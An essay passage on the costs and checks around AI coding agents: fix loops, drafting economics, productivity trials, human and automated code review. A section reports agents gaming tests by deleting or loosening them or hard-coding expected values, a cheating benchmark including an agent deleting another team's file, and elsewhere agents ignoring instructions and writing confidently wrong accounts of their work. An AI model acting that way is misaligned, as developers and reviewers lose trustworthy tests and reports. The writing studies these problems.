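Suppose each fix introduces r new faults on average. One bug then leads to 1 + r + r² + … fixes in total, or 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. At r = 0.2, that is 1.25 fixes per bug, which the user will hardly notice, but it is two at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list of faults doesn't shrink on average, however long the user keeps asking for fixes. Somebody who can read the code can lower r by rejecting fixes that would break something, or stop the cycle of fixes by making the change herself or going back to an earlier version. Peter Yang had neither option. In the post that Osmani quotes for the 70% figure, he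 wrote, "If I knew how the code worked I could probably fix it myself."

A developer who edits a draft by hand and then prompts the model again risks having the edit undone. Liang and colleagues gave five large models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.2, a completion and the developer's first edit to it, and asked each to predict the final version. On 15 small Python problems, 71% of these models' errors came from restoring the original completion over the developer's change. In one problem the developer had started to add a comment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 removed it and rewrote the loop below. The test was small, and the prompt didn't tell the models to leave the edit alone. But agents don't always follow explicit instructions, and their failure to do so was the most common complaint in the 2026 study of developer pushback.

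Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares how novices and experts fared in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to know the task, from novice to expert. It also looked for signs of trouble, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or an annoyed user. In troubled sessions, novices reached a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests or a matching commit 4% of the time, and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

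The loop may be getting less common. The share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over those seven months. Newer models may write code that breaks less often, but people also began using Claude Code more for writing and data analysis, which would lower the share even if the models had not changed.

### When a draft saves time

Whether drafting with a model is worth it at all depends on five quantities. Let w be the time it takes to write the code by hand, g the time to prompt for a draft, v the time to read it, f the time to fix it, and p the chance that the developer keeps it. She always pays g and v. If she keeps the draft, she also pays f, and if she discards it, she pays w for writing the code after all. The expected time is therefore

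g + v + pf + (1 − p)w

which is less than w when

p(w − f) > g + v.

The left side is the time she can expect to save on writing, and the right side is the time she spends before she knows whether she will save any. Dividing both sides by w − f gives the value of p above which drafting saves time on average. The table gives this value for a few invented cases, with times in minutes.

| Case | w | g | v | f | p must exceed |
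|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long task, quick read | 60 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| Hour-long task, careful read | 60 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 67% |
| Same quick read, but she could write it in 40 minutes | 40 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| Same quick read, but she could write it in half an hour | 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 100% |
| Two-hour task, careful read | 120 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 29% |

Fifteen more minutes of reading doubles the required chance from one third to two thirds. The third and fourth rows show that a developer who writes quickly needs a much more reliable model. In the fourth row, drafting can't save her any time even if she keeps every draft.

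The rule assumes that she can fall back on writing the code herself. For somebody who can't program, w is very large, so drafting looks worthwhile at almost any p, and so does each further re-prompt. This accounts for much of the appeal for non-engineers and helps explain why they keep re-prompting for so long.

### What happened in trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence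 interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

The trial measured some of the quantities in the rule. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's outputs. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of generated code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. If 44% is roughly p, it lies between the thresholds for a quick read and a careful one, and these developers read carefully and worked to high standards. The 44% is only a loose estimate of p, because a developer can reject several outputs on one task and still keep the next.

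A low w probably mattered too. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they already knew well. One developer said that no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of 44 of the tasks done with AI. Developers spent about 9% of their time on these tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Even if all of that was extra work, it comes to about 11% of the time the tasks would have taken without AI, less than the slowdown. The rest of the slowdown must have come from other things, such as prompting, waiting, idle time and failed attempts. One developer "wasted at least an hour" on a task with AI, then reverted all the changes and did it by hand.

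Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. A developer who correctly judged when AI was likely to save time would have skipped it otherwise and lost no time on average. These developers misjudged this beforehand, and months of practice didn't correct them, so feeling faster is weak evidence that a draft saved time.

The models in this trial are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten original developers who took part (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

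METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Under the rule, such tasks have a very large w, so drafting saves the most on them. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

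*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same data, starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks. One calculation that deliberately favours high values gives 20%. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

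Models have improved a good deal since then. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much time either model saves over writing by hand, but a gain of that size between two models from the same year makes it very unlikely that the 19% slowdown describes current tools.

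### Whether experts gain more

Osmani argued in 2024 that AI tools help experienced developers more than beginners because experienced developers can guide the model better. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research, much of it outside programming, in which less experienced workers gained more. Anthropic's sessions allow a partial test of these two views.

Novices had a verified success in 15% of all sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28% to 33%. Experts did little better than intermediates. The comparison holds the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and the broad occupation constant. Training as a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce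 counts as an expert in this scheme, even if she has never used Python.

These results fit only half of Osmani's claim, because knowing the subject helps but the subject needn't be code. The measure has weaknesses, though. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice. Sessions were judged successful by signs such as passing tests, commits or a satisfied user, and a session that produced the faulty download page could show all three. The accountant would notice a wrong total without reading any code, but she would be much less likely to notice that strangers can open her files.

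The sessions also show how often people succeeded with Claude but not how much they gained from it, since an expert might have done equally well without it. In the rule above, knowledge raises p and shortens reading and fixing, but it also shortens the time to write the code by hand. The people who gain most should be those who can judge a draft but would take a long time to write it, such as an experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language. METR's developers, by contrast, knew their code thoroughly, but one who had never used Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) estimated that AI had saved three hours on a task involving them.

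### The easiest cost to cut

The developer can only choose how long she spends reading the draft, because the task largely determines w, prompting is already short, and faults she has seen need fixing. Cutting reading from 25 minutes to 10 halves the chance of success she needs from the model. The rest of the calculation also looks better, because she spends no time on faults she hasn't noticed and discards fewer drafts. But the rule leaves out the harm from the errors she misses by reading less.

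Suppose that skimming lets one extra error through in every ten drafts a developer keeps, and that each error takes five hours to track down and repair later. That adds 30 minutes of work per kept draft, twice the time she saved by reading less. If each error took only an hour to repair, skimming would add six minutes per draft and save time overall. How closely to read therefore depends on how long a surviving error would take to repair, which the developer seldom knows when she reviews the diff. Skimming also adds to comprehension debt, which the rule doesn't account for either.

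Some of the reading that a developer skips is left to code reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as commits and meetings, from 718 companies that had adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made developers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output rose by less. After the agents were introduced, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

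## What human reviewers catch and miss

Longer reviews would be worth the wait if reviewers caught most of the errors developers overlooked. Suppose the developer who asked for the download page skims the draft, sees that its tests pass and opens a pull request. A colleague then has to notice the missing ownership check in code he neither wrote nor requested.

### Why the errors are hard to see

The colleague reads five lines, all of them correct. The fault is a missing line, and nothing in the code indicates that it's missing. He may well think of it if he has worked on the part of the application that stores documents, or if he once fixed a similar bug.

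A confusing name or a tangled condition used to suggest that the author hadn't fully understood the problem, and reviewers learned to slow down there. A model writes tidy, conventional code whether or not it solves the problem correctly, so a reviewer who relies on such signs will slow down in the wrong places. Odd code from a model is also hard to interpret. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, interviewed 32 practitioners about how they review. One of them, a game developer, gave human authors the benefit of the doubt over strangely complex code ("they went through the effort of writing this, so there's probably a reason"), but complex code from a model just looked strange to this developer.

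A reviewer who doubts a colleague's code can ask why it works that way, but the person who opened an agent's pull request may not know. The agent chose between options and made assumptions as it worked, and the session log usually stays on the developer's computer. The reviewer gets the finished code and a description, which the agent may also have written. Such descriptions sound confident even when they are wrong, as some of Claude's accounts of its own work were in Leith's logs.

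Showing reviewers the prompt partly fills this gap. Khojah and colleagues showed a prompt above each passage they had labelled as model-written, and 14 of the 32 participants reported using it. Seven treated it as documentation, five as a requirement to check the code against, and two as both. Checking against the prompt would have exposed the endlessly scrolling list that one developer got after asking for separate pages. On the download page, the same check would only reassure the reviewer, because the draft does everything the prompt asked for.

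### Experiments on judging code

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's 2022 Codex model (not the agent now sold under that name). Those with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. The model is long obsolete, so the experiment can't show how often current drafts are insecure. The overconfidence may persist with newer models, because it depends on how people judge code that looks finished.

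Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Saarland University (2025) described a study that compared programmers working with an AI assistant to pairs of human programmers. Those with the assistant were more likely to accept its suggestions uncritically, assuming the code would work. The study looked at programmers as they wrote code, though, and a reviewer who reads a finished change hours later may be more sceptical.

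*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label naming the code's author changes reviewers' decisions, as it should if their trust depends mainly on who wrote the code. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one GitHub suggestion, which is a set of replacement lines proposed in a review comment that others can accept with a single click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label named a human or an AI as the suggestion's source, and they controlled for whether the suggestion was correct.

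Participants accepted wrong proposals more often when the code was complex. Labeling code as model-written had no statistically supported effect on its own, and no supported influence on the effect of complexity. So requiring developers to disclose model-written code may have other merits, but it probably won't make reviewers reject more bad changes. Simplifying the code under review looks more promising, because reviewers seem to be most lenient with code they understand least, and a large, intricate change from an agent is hard to understand.

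This result is in some tension with Tang and colleagues' 2024 lab study, in which participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed more of its bugs. But Tang and colleagues' participants could run the programs and had to repair them, while Singh and colleagues' participants had to make one decision about someone else's proposal. Knowing where code came from may encourage people to test it without making them better at judging it by reading. Singh and colleagues also had a much larger sample, so their result deserves more weight on the narrower question of what reviewers accept.

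*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) found a bias against models in an experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant studied four real vulnerabilities. For each, they saw two patches side by side, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which compiled and passed the relevant tests. They rated the patches, chose the better one and explained their choice. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a model the other, and let them choose again.

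Both patches in each pair had already passed their tests, so the tests could not help participants choose. Participants at first favoured patches that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the vulnerability, kept the existing behaviour and looked easy to install. The preference for clear explanations is the most worrying for reviewing, since a model can write a clear explanation for a patch that doesn't work. After participants received further information, some switched to the patch they now believed a human had written, and a few gave that as their reason. Most ignored the information.

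Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to follow the gaze of 32 participants from 20 organisations as they read four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The files came from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021, so people had written all of the code. The researchers planted faults in it and marked some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a passage with the mark and others saw the same passage without it.

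People looked longer at the marked passages. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on the longest one, which had 25 lines, but the mark made almost no difference in very short passages. The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, and the mark didn't change their length. Many participants had said that they read model-written code more thoroughly, but by this measure they didn't.

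However, the measure is indirect. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its bugs, so the extra seconds may have been useful. Scoring whether participants found the planted faults would have settled the question, but they chose not to do it.

Very few studies have measured the share of errors that reviewers find. Of the experiments described here, only Tang and colleagues' did so. Their participants, mostly students, fixed about half of the bugs in early Copilot code. There seems to be no comparable figure for professionals reviewing a current agent's pull request, although companies rely on such reviews.

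Older research on code review gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch a high share of errors. Khojah and colleagues cite studies in which most of the changes that came out of review improved the code's structure or documentation, and only a minority corrected its behavior. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also cites a controlled study in which AI-written review comments didn't help expert developers find more high-severity issues.

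### What reviewers report and what they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Initially, 64.9% trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained at the end, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

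Respondents were also more likely to accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes (55.2%) than for human-written ones (28.5%), and less likely to accept test coverage. A reviewer who reasoned through critical cases for the download page would soon ask what happens when the wrong user requests a document. Unclear ownership, where nobody clearly takes responsibility for the code, was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when the change was AI-written and for 14.6% when it was not.

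*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond a passing test run, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to explain and check the change.

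These findings are self-reported, and other surveys show a gap between distrust and checking. Sonar, which sells static-analysis tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code* report in January 2026. It found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing. Sonar asked about developers' own commits, whereas Rahman and colleagues asked about approving a pull request. Developers who skip the check before committing may expect a reviewer to make up for it.

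In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests during about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines dropped from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

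Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers were getting used to approving the agents' pull requests. These pull requests hardly changed in size, so size doesn't explain the rise in approvals. In the same projects, people approved human-written pull requests less often as the months went on. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. The researchers think that reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were reliable would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

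The last step is weak because reviewers would also have approved more code and commented less if the agents' code had improved. All of the agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but over seven months the two rise together for any one person. Some reviewers (28%) became less approving. Reviewers objected less over time overall, but the records don't show whether the change was justified.

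In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 in their sample of public projects had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had dropped to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. Projects may have begun by merging agents' work unchecked and then brought it under their normal rules.

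The two findings can both be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what happened in the reviews that took place. The two studies also cover mostly different months. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results depend on definitions. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Counting her as the author makes more sense for catching errors, since she wrote the prompt and is likely to have the same blind spots when she reviews the code.

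### Comprehension debt and lost practice

Osmani merged a feature he had only skimmed, and three days later he couldn't explain it. This caused him no trouble on the day he merged it. Comprehension debt causes problems later, when somebody has to change the code, find a fault in it or review a change that depends on it. A team can accumulate a lot of it without noticing, because the software keeps working and the tests keep passing.

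The reviewer most likely to notice the missing ownership check on the download page is one who knows that each document belongs to one user, and people usually learn such facts by writing or repairing the relevant code. If an agent also wrote the storage code and nobody read it closely, the rule may exist in the database without anyone on the team knowing it. Each draft the team merges without understanding it then makes errors in later drafts a little harder to catch, and telling reviewers to be careful won't quickly fix this.

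Agarwal and colleagues include comprehension debt in a theory of how agents change code review. They had a language model sort and label 3,100 engineering articles and Reddit discussions, then built the theory largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Their main claim is that whether review gets better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and how the team organises review, not on AI alone. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and some of the texts may be model-written. It is useful because it states these beliefs precisely enough for other researchers to test.

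There is experimental support for a link between relying on a model and understanding less. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior developers, all regular Python users, worked on two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

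The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to rule out chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can see that code is wrong and explain why. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them to recognize such errors.

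Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole job or had it do their debugging mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood that code, scored 65% or more. Each subgroup was small, and participants chose how to work, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway. The pattern still suggests that developers who draft with a model can limit the loss by asking about the code before they accept it.

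The trial measured learning over about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. It does suggest a problem with training new reviewers. A junior developer who delegates drafting and debugging for two years will have dealt with fewer errors herself than her predecessors had, and she will then be asked to spot them in other people's pull requests. Nobody has yet followed developers for long enough to measure this effect.

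### A company that set out to double its output

Even a skilled reviewer finds less when there is too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that the company would use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and monthly logs of who used Cursor or Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during this period, but the logs don't show which model each developer used.

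A simple comparison of AI users with everybody else would mislead, because the early adopters had been far more productive before they adopted anything. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with his or her own earlier record, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. In its stricter version, the equation is

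log(y) = a + m + bA

where y is the number of pull requests that a developer opened in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and m is a term for the month that is the same for everybody. A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not. The effect of using AI is to multiply output by e^b. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the method credits AI with 1.5/1.2, or 25%.

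The estimate of b was 0.20, or about 22% more pull requests. The gain grew as developers used AI more, and when the model accounts for this, the estimate is 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Two other standard methods gave less certain estimates of only 14% to 18%, so it is clearer that AI use increased pull requests than by how much. The method also assumes that, without AI, its users' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Output before adoption supports this, but developers chose when to start using AI.

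The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that increase occurred in the same months for all developers, whether or not they used AI, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

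More developers were also active by then, so the total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers had grown by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
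| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The third row stays near half, but it is a share of a total that tripled, so the number of silent approvals tripled too. The median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before, while still writing about three commented reviews a month. Pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% of the total, which means roughly nine times as many if the earlier share also held in early 2025. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems. But reviewers who doubled their approvals without commenting more were either receiving much better code or reading less of it.

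Review also became slower for the changes that still received it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but didn't need more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to queues rather than extra repairs. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to completion at the peak in 2025. That figure then fell because more changes bypassed the queue for commented human reviews. In that queue, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

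Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported a much larger delay. Its 2025 report *The AI Productivity Paradox* drew on data from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. This doesn't contradict the 20% from He and colleagues, who held the size of the change, its author and the month constant to isolate the effect of AI authorship. Faros compared whole teams, so its figure also includes the effects of larger pull requests, longer queues and any other differences between the teams. That kind of figure is useful to a manager who wants to know how long changes will wait, but it is poor evidence that model-written code takes nearly twice as long to read. The Faros figure also predates the newer models and the automated reviewers that shortened the queues in 2026.

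The available measures show no rise in faults reaching the company's customers, even though a third of its changes received no human review. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. Anyone who wants to end human review could cite these figures, so it matters what they can detect.

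He and colleagues made a second check on whether authors had to repair their AI-authored changes more often. For each pull request merged after June 2025, they looked at whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-authored change, from a base of 45.5%. That increase alone doesn't show that the code was faulty, because people who use AI heavily open more pull requests of every kind. The researchers therefore ran the same test on new features, which a defect in the earlier change shouldn't cause. Those followed 4.8 points more often, from a base of 58.0%. The difference between the two increases was well under a point and could easily have arisen by chance. A two-week window gave the same result.

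Comparing fixes with features helps separate repairs from a general rise in activity, but both this comparison and the share of reverts are coarse checks. The records don't show which files a fix touched, so a fix may have had nothing to do with the change before it. The comparison can also miss a fault that a colleague repairs or that the author fixes a month later. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times overall, faster than any other kind, but the researchers didn't have the company's list of reported bugs and couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. The share of reverts also shrinks when the total number of changes grows quickly, whatever the quality of the new code. Automated review covered most of the changes by then and may have caught some of the problems people no longer looked for.

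He and his colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, which their data support, but they say they can't rule out slower damage. Both checks detect only faults that somebody has already noticed. The download page that doesn't verify ownership would pass both checks, because its author would have no reason to fix or revert it within two weeks unless a user changed the number in the address and reported the result.

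## What tests, scanners and AI reviewers add

The company that doubled its output left more and more of its reviewing to automated checks. Whether that works depends on which errors the checks find that a person would have missed. Each kind of check compares the code with something different, such as the project's older behavior or a list of known mistakes, and this largely determines which errors it can find.

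### Type checkers and existing tests

A type checker confirms, without running the code, that every operation receives the kind of value it expects. If the discount draft compares an expiry date with text, or calls a function that doesn't exist, the checker reports the line within seconds. Agents can also run the checker and fix such mistakes before a person sees the draft.

The type checker misses the time-zone error because Python gives a date and time the same type whether it comes from the server's clock or the shop's. A team can catch more errors by giving an important distinction its own type. Suppose the document project has its own function for sending files, which accepts only a `PermittedDocument`, and the only way to get one is to call another function that returns one only if the document belongs to the current user. A draft that skips the ownership check then fails the type check,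 provided it uses the project's function and not Flask's. Somebody still has to think of the rule once, when writing these functions.

Existing tests check that the project still behaves as it did before a change, so they catch an agent that breaks an old feature while adding a new one. Zietsman (2026) points out that they also protect code during refactoring. An agent trying to make code more readable may delete a check that looks unnecessary. If the team already has the two-user test for the download page, that test will fail when the agent deletes the ownership check. A new feature doesn't have such a test yet.

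Passing the existing tests is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified pairs real GitHub issues with tests from the projects concerned, and SWE-ABS later added stricter tests for the same issues. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 patches by 39 coding agents that had passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 18.6%. The share that was wrong must be lower, because the stricter tests derive from the official fix and some of them check details that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function.

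### Tests that the model writes itself

When no test exists, the agent usually writes one. Suppose a shop in Los Angeles runs its server on UTC and has a discount code that expires on 30 June. The agent takes this to mean midnight UTC at the end of that day and writes a function that refuses the discount from then on. It also writes two tests, which check that the discount works a minute before midnight UTC and is refused a minute after. Both pass. But midnight UTC is 5 p.m. in Los Angeles, so a customer who tries the discount code at 6 p.m. that day pays full price.

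These tests are careful, with one on each side of the boundary, but they make the error harder to find because a reviewer who sees them will assume that somebody has thought about expiry. The agent based both the code and the expected results on the same interpretation of the request. Its tests can therefore expose code that doesn't do what the model intended, as several of Claude's tests did in Leith's logs, but they can't expose a misunderstanding of the request.

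Zietsman summarises a 2025 study which found that errors in checks written by language models clustered tightly, while human programmers' errors varied widely. The models' test suites concentrated on the mistakes that models make and neglected the wider range of mistakes that people make.

The remedy is for the expected result to come from someone other than the model. Zietsman recommends scenarios, short structured statements that a tool can run as tests. One for the shop could read:

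```
Given a discount code that expires on 30 June
And a shop in Los Angeles
When a customer uses the code at 6 pm on 30 June, Los Angeles time
Then the discount applies
```

The owner could write this scenario without knowing any Python, and the draft would fail it. The agent can write the code that connects the scenario to the program, since the expected result is already set. This only works if the owner thinks of trying an evening in Los Angeles.

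### Passing the tests without doing the work

An agent that can't make a test pass by writing correct code can instead delete the test, loosen its comparison, or make the program return the one value the test expects. Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent meets the measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

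| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are uncertain. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark also counts other bad shortcuts besides faked tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. So the table ranks models by how often they take bad shortcuts of any kind, and a developer who uses Fable 5.2 shouldn't expect 4% of her test results to be fake.

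The wording of the task also matters. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A project can block the crudest forms of cheating by running its tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, and a reviewer can first check whether the diff changes or removes any tests. Neither precaution helps against a program written to fit the specific values in the tests.

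### Static analysis

Static analysis tools come with a list of known mistakes, so nobody has to supply expected results. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, follows data through a program. If text from the shop's discount field reaches a database command without first being made safe, CodeQL reports the whole path. Bandit, a simpler scanner for Python, looks for individual calls that are often dangerous. Neither is likely to detect the missing line on the download page.

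In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) measured how much scanner reports help a model fix weaknesses in its own code. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 requests, each chosen because it tends to produce one of nine known weaknesses. CodeQL and Bandit scanned every draft, and a model acting as reviewer wrote notes on it. In half of the runs, the model that wrote the draft then had to fix it using only the reviewer's notes and some background on the weaknesses. In the other half, it also received the scanners' reports.

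| Model | Drafts with no findings | Findings per draft | After a fix using the notes | After a fix using notes and scanner reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9% | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.8% | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |

The scanners' reports helped every model, though they helped Sonnet 5 only slightly and Haiku, the weakest, enough to finish close to the others. But Surikov graded the fixes with the same two scanners whose reports the models had read, so the last column mainly shows that the warnings went away. The column before it is better evidence of improvement, since the models hadn't seen the reports when they produced those results.

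Between 15% and 22% of the fixes also introduced a kind of finding that the draft didn't have, and about 70% of those added only one new finding. The average across all repairs was nearly 0.3 new findings per repaired program. At that rate, by the earlier calculation on repeated fixes, a loop of scanning and fixing should settle quickly. But Surikov ran only one round and could count only the faults that the scanners recognise.

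Scanning is still useful after code passes its functional tests. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, a 2025 study, ran the SonarQube scanner on Java code that several models had written for 4,442 tasks. Every model produced both bugs and vulnerabilities, including in code that passed its functional tests.

### A second model as reviewer

An AI reviewer reads the diff and the surrounding project and lists its findings, as a colleague would. Unlike a scanner, it isn't limited to a fixed list of patterns. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) compared language models of the time with static analysis on 534 files from four open-source projects. The models were already better at finding security defects, especially in shorter files.

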